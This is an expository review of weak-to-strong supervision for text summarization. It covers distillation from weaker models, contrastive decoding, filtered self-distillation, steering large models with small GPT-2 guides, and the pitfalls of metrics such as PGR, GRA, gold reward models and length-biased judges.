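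Suppose a weak supervisor writes Summary B for the roommate post. After "has stopped paying the", the student might give "bills" a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss. After "and we", it might give "fight" a probability of only 0.02, because the post mentions no fights, which adds 3.91. The invented detail causes the larger correction because the loss is computed the same way whether the student failed to predict a correct word or the supervisor wrote a wrong one.

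The student also learns to leave out what the supervisor leaves out. Training on each token of Summary B lowers the probability of the alternatives, including any mention of the 340 dollars, and training on the end marker makes the student more likely to stop without mentioning them. The student learns the supervisor's style in the same way, such as the usual length of its summaries and its tendency to end them with a question.

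A supervisor can rank summaries correctly without being able to write good ones. For example, it can label Summary A as better than Summary B even if it would always have written something like B itself.

Over many summaries, the average loss is lowest when the student gives each summary the same probability as the supervisor, so with enough data and training the student would become a copy of the supervisor. Even a copy could write better summaries than the supervisor if the supervisor's errors were random. If the supervisor invents a fight in one of every ten posts like this one, the copy gives the invention a probability of about 0.1, and a student that always writes its most probable next token would usually leave it out. But if the supervisor nearly always omits sums of money, the student will too.

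### Larger students trained on weak text

A direct test would train a larger model on a smaller model's summaries, then compare it with the smaller model and with the same larger model trained on good reference summaries. Such tests are hard to find for summarization. In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's output, but the teacher is usually the stronger model. *Less is More* (2025), for example, uses a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.2-billion-parameter student on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Two studies of other tasks come closer to the direct test.

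Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) include all the comparisons in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, but their generation task is slot filling, in which the model writes out the details requested in a command to a home assistant, such as the name of a restaurant. They fine-tuned five small models (0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters) on correct answers and used each one's output to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680 on a measure that gives partial credit for near matches, and the student trained on correct answers scored 0.748. Three of the five weakly trained students beat their supervisors and two did slightly worse. The best PGR was about 0.40.

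Training one student on all five supervisors worked better. For $N$ supervisors, the simplest version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the output of supervisor $i$, $T_i$ is its length and $\lambda_i$ is a fixed weight. Dividing by the length stops a supervisor that writes long outputs from dominating. This student scored 0.716, well above the best supervisor. The Bayesian version, in which the student also learns how much the supervisors vary, scored 0.721 when combined with a term that trains the student on its own predictions. A final round of DPO, in which the supervisors ranked the student's outputs, raised the score to 0.724. These last two increases are small compared with the variation between runs, so most of the gain came from using several supervisors.

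For summaries, using several supervisors would help when only one of them invents a detail. If one of five equally weighted supervisors invents the fights, four fifths of the training signal for that post comes from summaries without them. Using several supervisors would not help if they all left out the debt. Slot filling also has correct answers on which good supervisors converge, whereas five good summaries of one post may have little wording in common. Selecting a single output by the supervisors' combined probabilities was much less reliable than training on all their outputs. It scored 0.703 with three supervisors but only 0.671 with five.

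*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tests open-ended writing, which is more like summarization, but it does not train any student on good references. The supervisors have 3 billion parameters and the students have 7 or 8 billion, and both could follow instructions before the experiment. Each score is the average of four win rates on two instruction-following benchmarks.

| Model | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
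|---|---|---|
| Supervisor before preference training | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Student before any weak supervision | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student imitating the supervisor from before preference training | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Student imitating the supervisor after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Student trained with Tao and Li's ranking method | 43.5 | 32.6 |

Imitating the original supervisor made both students much worse. The Qwen student fell from 35.2 to almost exactly its supervisor's level, and the Llama student fell below its supervisor. Imitating the improved supervisor left the students about where they had started. The improved supervisor was trained with DPO, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO scored 37.8, so even then the student probably didn't overtake its supervisor. Imitation also damaged other skills. The Qwen student's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell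 from 80.4% to 75.3%.

Tao and Li's method did much better with supervision from models of the same size, which supports the argument that weak models are more useful as judges than as writers. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) found a similar advantage for ranking when the teacher was strong. A smaller student trained on news summaries with a loss that ranks candidates beat a 3-billion-parameter student that only imitated GPT-4's summaries. GPT-4 also judged the results, so they mainly show that ranking was a better way to teach GPT-4's preferences.

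Training a student model to match a small model's probabilities, rather than its finished text, has mixed effects. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested this during pretraining. An 8-billion-parameter student was worse at predicting text like its training data with every smaller teacher, but weak teachers still helped with unfamiliar text and later tasks. This suggests that copying a weak model can be useful even when it makes some predictions worse, though the result may not apply to summarization, which is very different from pretraining.

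### Contrastive decoding

If the student will copy what it reads, one remedy is to get better text from the supervisor. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* does this by comparing the supervisor after preference training, $\pi_w$, with the same model before it, $\pi_w^{\text{ref}}$. At each position, the method gives every possible next token a score:

$$g(y_t) = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_w^{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha \log \pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

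The first term favours tokens that preference training made more probable. Its sum over a text is proportional to DPO's implicit reward, so the supervisor's learned preferences guide the text it generates. The second term favours tokens to which the trained supervisor assigns high probability. When $\alpha$ is 1, only this term remains and the method reduces to ordinary decoding. The method also excludes any token far less probable than the supervisor's most probable token, because the ratio in the first term can be large even for a nonsensical word.

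Suppose a summary of the roommate post begins "My roommate". The trained supervisor gives "has" a probability of 0.5 and "lost" 0.3, while the earlier version gave them 0.6 and 0.1. Ordinary decoding favours "has", which could lead to Summary B. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the scores are −0.39 for "has" and 0.18 for "lost", so the supervisor now favours "lost", which leads to a mention of the lost job. If preference training had left both probabilities unchanged, the first term would be zero for both words and the contrast would not help. The method can therefore strengthen improvements that preference training has begun, but it can't add a skill that both versions lack.

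Qwen students that imitated the contrastive text scored 48.0 and Llama students scored 36.7, both better than with Tao and Li's method. A further round of DPO raised the scores to 52.7 and 41.6, with the supervisor's contrastive text treated as the better reply and the student's own ordinary text as the worse one. The assumption that the supervisor's text is better becomes less plausible as the student improves, and the gains were smaller when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. None of the tests involved summarization.

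*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between the predictions of a better and a worse weak model, adds it to the student's original predictions, and trains the student towards the result. It does not use the supervisor's text, arguing that direct imitation limits the student to a less capable model's behaviour and damages its general ability. *Allspark* (2026) says that recent methods likewise often transfer what a weak model has learned rather than its whole behaviour. A summarizer could, for example, learn from the weak model to mention the question at the end of a post while keeping its own factual accuracy.

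### Summaries found among GPT-2's sentences

Another way to use a weak model is to filter its output. Jung, West and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization*, built a summarizer using models that could not summarize when prompted. The teachers were GPT2-XL for general text and BioGPT for biomedical text, each with 1.5 billion parameters. When a model continues the same passage many times, it often writes sentences with overlapping meanings, and the method relies on this overlap.

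The teacher first writes a context of one to five sentences. For general text, a short prompt such as a news agency's dateline starts it off. The teacher then writes 100 different next sentences for that context. Every ordered pair of these sentences is a candidate, with one sentence as the source and the other as its summary, which makes 9,900 candidates per context. Most are useless, so three filters select the rest:

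- A separate language model trained to recognize entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from another, must give a probability of at least 0.75 that the summary follows from the source.
- The summary must be less than 80% as long as the source.
- Among near-duplicate pairs, only the one with the highest entailment score stays.

In one surviving pair, the source quotes the energy company Total as saying that the wind is dispersing a small gas cloud and blowing it away from a platform. The summary reads "The gas cloud is small and blowing away, Total said."

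Jung and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on the surviving pairs. They then had the model summarize new sentences from the teachers, removed the poor summaries with the same filters, and trained it again on the rest. The process also produced a dataset of 1.5 million sentences with summaries.

The student was tested on Gigaword, a benchmark for summarizing single sentences. BERTScore measures how similar a summary is in meaning to a reference summary, and ROUGE-L measures similarity by the word sequences they share. Six crowd workers also rated 100 summaries per model from 1 to 3.

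| Model | Faithfulness | Concision | Fluency | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained by Impossible Distillation | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.46 | 30.3 | 85.1 |
| T5-large, trained on filtered ParaBank pairs | 2.17 | 1.96 | 2.21 | 29.6 | 77.5 |
| Referee, distilled from GPT-3 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.45 | 29.2 | 78.2 |
| ChatGPT | 2.44 | 2.32 | 2.55 | 33.6 | 84.8 |

The student received higher ratings than ChatGPT for faithfulness and concision, but lower ratings for fluency. By the metric that Jung and colleagues consider most reliable, it came close to ChatGPT on two of three paraphrasing benchmarks and scored slightly higher on the third.

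The filters contribute a great deal, because the entailment model, not GPT-2, determined which sentence summarizes which. The method therefore has a second source of supervision, with a skill GPT-2 lacks. But the filters alone don't explain the result. The same student did much worse when trained on pairs from ParaBank, a large collection of paraphrases made by machine translation, even though those pairs had passed the same summarization filters. Jung and colleagues don't describe a second round of training for that student, so some of the gap may come from the extra round.

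They separated the steps only for paraphrasing, where T5-large was again the student. The scores below are higher for paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the wording.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's paraphrases | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases, plus a round on the student's own output | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases, filtered | 64.1 |
| Filtered pairs from the small teacher | 64.0 |
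| Filtered pairs from the small teacher, plus a round on the student's own output | 67.1 |

After filtering, the small teacher's sentences were as useful as ChatGPT's. Filtering ChatGPT's data raised the score by 1.2 points, and adding the student's own output to the small teacher's data raised it by 3.1. The second gain can't be credited to the student's output alone, because the filters also selected that output and the final dataset was several times larger. No experiment trained a student on the small teacher's unfiltered pairs, so the filters' full effect is unknown.

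The student has half as many parameters as its teacher, so this is not a weak-to-strong experiment in the usual sense. Jung and colleagues also didn't compare the student with a T5-large trained on Gigaword's own references. The filters would miss more problems in summaries of Reddit posts. An entailment check tests whether the post supports the summary and doesn't detect omissions. It would reject Summary B's claim about fights, but it would accept "My roommate owes me money", which follows from the post and leaves out the writer's question.

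### Students that match or pass their teachers

Several summarization studies report students that beat their teachers, though none has a student larger than its teacher. Liu, Shen and Lapata (2020), in *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization*, gave the student the same size and design as its teacher. They trained it on human reference summaries and on the teacher's probabilities $\pi_T$ together:

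$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

If the reference summary for the roommate post begins "Roommate lost", ordinary imitation treats "lost" as the only correct second word. A teacher that gives "lost" a probability of 0.4 and "owes" 0.3 trains the student to treat both as reasonable. Liu and colleagues also added random variation to the teacher's predictions and deleted or replaced some of the words and sentences in the student's input.

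The share of summary sentences that an automatic checker judged consistent with the article rose from 23.7% to 24.8% on CNN and Daily Mail news, and from 38.7% to 39.9% on XSum. Crowd workers compared the two models' summaries of 20 articles from each dataset and chose the student's as more informative 60% and 64% of the time. They found the teacher's more fluent, perhaps because the student wrote in a clipped style. Training still used the references, so a student trained only on a weak model's text might not improve in the same way.

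In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a teacher model write ten candidate summaries for each article and kept the one that scored highest on a combination of automatic faithfulness metrics. They then trained a student of the same size on these summaries and the original references. The student wrote its own summaries without the compute-intensive selection step, and became the teacher for the next round.

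| Model on XSum | Factual error rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 65.4% | 36.2 |
| First teacher, with selection | 56.3% | 36.5 |
| Student after one round | 58.8% | 36.6 |
| Student after two rounds | 54.0% | 36.0 |
| Student after five rounds | 45.9% | 33.6 |

The student passed its first teacher after two rounds, but the improvement is uncertain. The error rate comes from one of the metrics used to build the selection score, so some of the gain could come from over-optimizing that metric. Wan and colleagues had people rate the selection method but not the distilled students. Their main results also give the teacher's method a lower error rate, 51.5%, which the student beat only after three rounds. The drop in ROUGE-L is hard to interpret because more than 70% of XSum's references contain unsupported details, and a faithful summary will match them less closely.

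Impossible Distillation and this study both select from one model's outputs before training the next model on them. A weak supervisor could select from its own summaries in the same way if it judged summaries better than it wrote them. The student would then learn only from the supervisor's better summaries, but selection would not help if every summary left out the same fact.

Good human references are not always the best training data. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 1,000 Canadian court opinions, with summaries written by legal experts, GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-14B. They scored each summary from 0 to 1 by how much of the important legal argument it covered correctly. GPT-5-mini's own summaries scored 0.742 and Qwen3-14B's scored 0.738.

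| Student | Untrained | Expert summaries | GPT-5-mini's summaries | Qwen3-14B's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.621 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.522 | 0.599 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| 4 billion | 0.631 | 0.571 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| 8 billion | 0.658 | 0.526 | 0.741 | 0.781 |

Students with at least 1.7 billion parameters did better when trained on either teacher's summaries than on the experts'. For the smallest student, the experts' summaries worked better than GPT-5-mini's and were not statistically distinguishable from Qwen3-14B's. The 8-billion-parameter student also scored 0.043 higher than Qwen3-14B itself, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of test opinions. The 4-billion-parameter student's lead of 0.006 could be chance. The score measures coverage, so it is weak evidence of whether these students write better summaries overall.

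Training on expert summaries made the two largest students worse than leaving them untrained. Elaraby and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's wording was the easiest for the untrained students to predict and the experts' was the hardest. They suggest that 1,000 examples were too few to learn the experts' style. Some expert-trained students wrote a single sentence, and others described the procedure but left out the court's decision. A shared model family doesn't fully explain the advantage of Qwen3-14B's summaries, because a Llama model also did better with them (0.746) than with the experts' (0.482). The training setup may also have put the expert summaries at a disadvantage, because it cut the opinions off at 4,096 tokens, so an expert's summary could include facts that the student never saw.

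In the direct test on summaries, a student trained on human references is supposed to show the ceiling. If those references are hard to learn, that student could score below the supervisor, which would make the PGR meaningless. A weak supervisor from the student's own model family might write text that is easier to learn, but its mistakes would be easier to learn too.

Most of the improvement in legal coverage came from the first ten training summaries. The students probably learned what a summary should include rather than how to understand a court opinion. If that is also true of larger students, a weak supervisor might need to provide only a few good summaries, which people could check by hand. However, imitating Qwen3-14B raised the share of important facts that the smallest student got wrong from 10% to 12%, even though the share it omitted fell from 56% to 31%.

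## Whether the student writes better summaries than its supervisor

The training experiments on TL;DR mostly show that a student improved, or that it did about as well as one trained on human labels. Neither result shows that the student writes better summaries than the weak model that supervised it.

### Three bars for a student

Researchers can compare a student's summaries with three other sets. Comparing them with the supervisor's summaries shows whether the student has overtaken the weak model. Comparing them with summaries from the student without the supervision, either as an SFT baseline or with only a prompt, shows whether the supervision helped. Comparing them with summaries from the same student trained on human labels, the human-label ceiling, shows how much quality the summaries lose when the labels are weak.

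A student may write better summaries than its supervisor but worse ones than the same model trained on human labels. Beating the supervisor doesn't prove that the weak labels helped, because a large model may write better summaries than a small one before it has seen any weak labels. Matching the model trained on human labels proves little if those labels barely improved it.

The main studies that trained students on TL;DR did not compare the students' summaries with their supervisors'. Two studies, *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did score the small model's own summaries, but they used the small model to steer a larger one as it wrote, without training the larger one.

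| Study | Supervisor's own summaries | Student without the supervision | Same student with better labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li | No | No | Yes |
| Afzali and colleagues | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues (steering) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a gold reward model's labels |
| Ding and colleagues (steering) | Yes | Yes | No |

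Tao and Li did not compare the student's summaries with its supervisor's, but they could have done so with little extra work. Their supervisor, OPT-125M, had learned to write summaries before it labelled any pairs, so it could have summarized the test posts, and the gold reward model could have scored the results. Afzali and colleagues' scoring heads can't write summaries because they replace the layer that produces words. On TL;DR, Lee and colleagues used annotators at least as large as the student, as did Guo and colleagues, so neither group could have shown a student writing better summaries than a smaller supervisor on that dataset.

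Tao and Li's closest test of this question used dialogue rather than summaries. They scored each model's replies by how similar in meaning they were to the replies people had preferred, then measured how the scores correlated between models. The weakly trained student's scores correlated more strongly with those of the student trained on human labels ($R^2$ of 0.58) than with the supervisor's (0.49). They conclude that the student does more than imitate its supervisor, but the two students might resemble each other only because they began as the same pretrained model. The correlations also don't show which model's replies were better.

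### Why GRA does not give a PGR

With the 13-billion-parameter OPT student, Afzali and colleagues found a GRA of 53.5% for weak labels and 57.0% for human labels. A GRA of 50% means no change from the SFT baseline, so the weak labels kept half of the gain:

$$\frac{53.5-50}{57.0-50} = 0.5.$$

This calculation measures progress from the student's own baseline, whereas a PGR measures it from the supervisor's performance, so the result of 0.5 is not a PGR. The calculation uses no data on OPT-125M's summaries. If those summaries beat the student's SFT baseline on 20% of posts, the PGR would be (53.5 − 20) / (57.0 − 20), or 0.91, and if they beat it on 52%, the PGR would be 0.30.

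Even the figure of one half is uncertain. The two students started from different SFT baselines, so their gains are not quite comparable. Across the eight TL;DR students, the same ratio ranges from −1.4 for the smallest OPT model to 2.1 for the smallest Qwen model. The denominator is very small in both cases, because human labels raised GRA by less than 4 points.

GRA also ignores the size of each improvement. In one dialogue example from Afzali and colleagues, the trained student's reply scores 15.44 and the baseline's −7.88, while in another the scores are 7.66 and 1.28. Each counts as one win. A student that slightly improved most summaries and ruined a few could therefore have a high GRA but write worse summaries on average.

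### Better than the Reddit authors

Researchers have also compared students' summaries with the ones people wrote of their own posts. In the study by Lee and colleagues, raters preferred the student's summaries 79% of the time when it was trained on PaLM 2 L's labels and 80% of the time when it was trained on human labels. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons about 70% of the time.

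Two other models in that study give better evidence of what human judgements add. A model with 12.9 billion parameters that had only imitated the authors' summaries won 43% of comparisons with them. A model about a tenth of that size, with 1.3 billion parameters, won 61% after also learning from human comparisons of summaries.

None of these students overtook its supervisor in the weak-to-strong sense. Reddit posters wrote the examples to imitate, but paid labelers or PaLM 2 L made the judgements, and the students' summaries were not compared with any written by these judges. The posters' summaries are also a low standard for comparison, because posters have no instructions to cover the story's main points and write for readers who can scroll up to the full text.

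### Large models steered by GPT-2

Only the steering experiments report direct scores on TL;DR for both a small model and the larger one it guides. Zhou and colleagues used two versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after further training with DPO. At each step, the large model writes four five-token continuations for each of four unfinished summaries. The method scores each of the 16 results by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the DPO version gives the text and the probability that the fine-tuned version gives it. This is DPO's implicit reward without the constant $\beta$. The method keeps the four highest-scoring results and repeats the process until the summaries are complete.

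Suppose the large model has begun two summaries of the roommate post, "Roommate lost his job" and "My roommate and I keep fighting". If DPO multiplied GPT-2's probability of the first beginning by 1.5 and of the second by 0.8, their scores are 0.41 and −0.22. The search then favours the first, even if GPT-2 couldn't have written either.

Zhou and colleagues found that most of the large models already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2 before any steering. Steering still improved them, almost to the level of large models trained directly on the same preference data. In one example, the small model helped despite writing a bad summary itself. The post's writer had asked her boyfriend for exclusivity, and he had hesitated. The tuned GPT-2 wrote that the boyfriend "insists on exclusivity", and its summary scored −1.05. Llama-3-8B's summary scored 2.27 without steering and 2.88 with it. Both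 Llama summaries have 44 words.

Ding and colleagues replaced the beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, which records the partial summaries it has tried and can return to an earlier one. They report average gold rewards on TL;DR for eight large models. The tuned GPT-2 scored 0.12 on its own, and the version before DPO scored −0.25.

| Large model | No steering | Best of 16 summaries | Beam search | Tree search |
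|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |

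GPT-2's guidance raised Llama-3-8B's score by 0.62, from 1.57 without steering to 2.19. The abstract gives the starting score as 1.89, but that is the score of the competing beam search. If score differences translate into preferences by the Bradley–Terry formula, as both studies assume, the judge would choose the steered summary over the unsteered one about 65% of the time.

The six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the small GPT-2 without its help, so comparing them with this supervisor is uninformative. The two larger GPT-2 models started below the small GPT-2 and finished above it, so the guidance itself made them better than their supervisor. However, they had no training in summarization, and some of their gain may come from simply learning what a TL;DR looks like.

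Weak guidance also made some models worse. Choosing the best of 16 complete summaries by GPT-2's score hurt three of the eight models, and beam search hurt two. Tree search improved all eight, but Ding and colleagues chose its settings from nine combinations and gave the other methods one fixed setting each.

Both studies also have a circular design. In each, the gold reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on OpenAI's human comparisons, relabeled the pairs that trained GPT-2 and then scored the steered summaries. GPT-2 therefore learned the gold model's preferences, including its mistakes, and a steered summary that the gold model scores too highly because of those mistakes counts as an improvement. The gold model agreed with the human labels 73.6% of the time in the first study and 72% in the second.

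Steering doesn't change the large model's parameters, so without GPT-2 it writes as it did before. The search can only choose among continuations that the large model already produces. These results therefore show that a small model's preferences can be used to select summaries better than those the small model writes, but they don't show that a student trained on its labels would learn to write such summaries.

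### How weak judgements can produce better writing

Guo and colleagues' point that judging is easier than writing applies even to short summaries. A writer with a 2% chance of a mistake at each token would make at least one mistake in about 45% of 30-token summaries. A judge only has to notice which of two summaries has the worse mistake.

A small calculation shows how this lets a student pass its supervisor. Suppose that the student writes a good summary with probability $p$ and a poor one otherwise, and that the supervisor picks the good one from a mixed pair with probability $q$. The student writes two summaries and the supervisor chooses one. The chosen summary is good with probability

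$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

Suppose a student writes good summaries 50% of the time, and a supervisor chooses between two of them. If the supervisor picks the good one 61% of the time when only one is good, which is about the accuracy of the weak supervisors on TL;DR, the chosen summary is good 55.5% of the time. A student that learns to write like the chosen summaries will have improved, and the process can repeat. This result doesn't depend on how well the supervisor writes, so a supervisor that writes good summaries only 20% of the time could still help this student.

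The factor $2q-1$ is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.22 at 61% accuracy. Suppose that 100 pairs all test whether a faithful summary is better than one with an invented detail, and that the supervisor's errors are independent. On average, 61 labels will be right and 39 wrong, and the majority will be right about 99% of the time. A student that generalizes from all 100 pairs will almost certainly learn to prefer faithful summaries, even though the supervisor is unreliable on each pair.

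Label errors weaken the training signal. When labels are right 61% of the time, the score gap that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss is $\log(0.61/0.39)$, or 0.45. This is far smaller than the gap that perfect labels would produce, but the order is still correct. The student loses this advantage if it trains long enough to memorize individual labels, because it then also learns the 39% that are wrong.

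Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel. Suppose the supervisor favors longer summaries. It labels 80% of pairs correctly when the better summary is the longer one, but only 42% when the better summary is the shorter one. If both kinds of pair are equally common, its overall accuracy is again 61%. Yet on the second kind, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 16 percentage points, and more data will only strengthen the student's preference for longer summaries. The student could learn to add invented fights to the roommate summary because they make it longer.

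Ding and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit in their argument for steering. Under idealized conditions, they show that the weak model's score is a rescaled version of the true reward:

$$r_{\text{weak}}(x,y) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + \text{constant} + \Delta(x,y),$$

where $\alpha$ is positive and $\Delta$ collects all departures from the ideal. The weak model ranks summaries correctly as long as $\Delta$ is small or about the same for every candidate. A taste for length violates this condition, because $\Delta$ then grows with each added word, and a search for the highest score will find the summaries where it is largest.

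In Tao and Li's dialogue experiments, random errors did much more harm than an equal number of the supervisor's patterned errors. This seems to contradict this account, in which only random errors should cancel out. The supervisor's errors probably did less harm because they were mostly on close calls, where a wrong label matters little.

### What each metric can miss

Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE score a summary by its similarity to a reference summary, so a summary that improves on the reference can't score higher than the reference itself would. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from their supervised models. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, which might be better than those of the people it learned from, agreement was only about 50%, no better than chance.

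Gold reward models don't need a reference summary, but they reflect the preferences in their training data. Tao and Li scored their TL;DR students with OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), as did Afzali and colleagues. Its training data include OpenAI's summary comparisons, which the supervisors and the human-label students were also trained on. OpenAssistant reports that the model is 71.5% accurate on the validation part of that collection.

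This overlap could favour either kind of student. The evaluator may have trained on the same labels as the human-label students, which would make it more likely to score their summaries highly. But the weak supervisor may have learned the same shortcuts as the evaluator from the same data, and the evaluator would then give higher scores to a student that copied them. The evaluator also has only about 0.4 billion parameters, fewer than every student it scored and slightly fewer than Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the weak supervisors.

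If the evaluator's errors were independent of the students' habits, they would only make differences look smaller. For example, a student that truly improved on 60% of posts would have a GRA of 56% under an evaluator that is right 80% of the time. Shared habits are a bigger problem because they can make a decline look like a gain.

The sample summaries in Zhou and colleagues suggest what such habits might be, although their scores come from a different gold reward model. Without steering, GPT-2 XL copied most of the relationship post's last paragraph, 97 words almost unchanged, and scored 1.77. After direct training it wrote a genuine summary of 37 words, which scored only 1.85. Steering lengthened Llama-2-7B's summary from 31 words to 73 and raised its score from 1.98 to 2.80. The longer summary says the writer can't imagine her life without her boyfriend, which the post doesn't mention.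 One post can't establish a general bias, but averages like those in the table wouldn't reveal one.

Language models acting as judges are sensitive to their instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with a prompt that also asked for concision, so changing the prompt changed which method won. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

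Tao and Li used GPT-4 to judge dialogue and told it to consider depth and level of detail, which probably also favours long answers. Their win rates between weak and human labels were close to 50%, but each came from only 100 prompts, so chance could move a rate by 10 points.

Human judges are the best available standard for short summaries, but they disagree so often that researchers need large samples. Researchers need about 400 independent comparisons to distinguish a true win rate of 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence. Hurried judges also miss errors, so a fluent summary with a reversed detail can beat an accurate one.

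Length affects almost all of these judges, and researchers can partly correct for it. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a summary wins from its length relative to its rival's:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\rho).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the two lengths, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the raters' choices. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the estimated win rate for summaries of equal length. With $a = -1.1$ and $b = 1.5$, for example, a summary 30% longer than the other wins 70% of the time, but one of equal length wins 60%.

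In their study, the student trained on PaLM 2 L's labels and the one trained on human labels both wrote about 160 characters per summary, while the SFT baseline wrote 132. Correcting for length lowered the students' win rates over the baseline from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. This removed more than half of each student's margin above 50%, but the two students remained equally good. The win rate of Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model against the Reddit authors fell less, from about 70% to about 65%.

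An adjusted win rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, because some longer summaries are better for including the debt or the writer's question, and the adjustment can remove credit for that. The adjusted rate is most useful for checking whether a student has learned anything besides writing more. The gold rewards and GRAs from the training experiments aren't adjusted for length, so part of the benefit of weak labels on TL;DR could come from longer summaries.

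### Short posts and superhuman summaries

Weak-to-strong experiments are meant to help people supervise models whose work they can't check. TL;DR posts, however, have at most 512 tokens and mostly describe everyday problems. A labeler can read one in a couple of minutes, compare both summaries with it and recheck any doubtful detail. The task is hard for the small supervisor but not for people, and the largest students trained on weak labels have only 14 billion parameters.

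The human labels also limit what the experiments can detect. If a student's summary included a point that most readers of the post miss, labelers might mark it as wrong, and a gold reward model trained on their choices would probably score it low too. A superhuman summarizer could therefore score below the human-label ceiling, which is the level reached by training on ordinary readers' judgements.

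Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why such experiments may make weak supervision look easier than it will be. First, pretraining data contain many examples of people doing the tasks. This is especially true of TL;DR, since Reddit users have posted millions of summaries. A student may need little supervision to produce the kind of work it has already seen, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for it to learn from. Second, future models may be better at imitating human mistakes than current students are at imitating a small model's mistakes, because the text they learn from contains many human mistakes. Future students would then pick up a human preference for length or confident wording more easily than current students pick up GPT-2's peculiarities.

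Larger models can still benefit from weaker ones on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to steer Llama-3-70B-Instruct on general instructions, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with its own. The guidance raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the smaller model's win rate alone was only 13.2%. Beam search without the small model reached 34.9%, so the guidance probably accounts for most of the gain. The judge was again stronger than the supervisor.

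A closer test for summaries would use documents too long for the supervisor to read in full, such as court records or books. Readers with more time could check the student's summaries against the whole text, including the parts the supervisor never saw.
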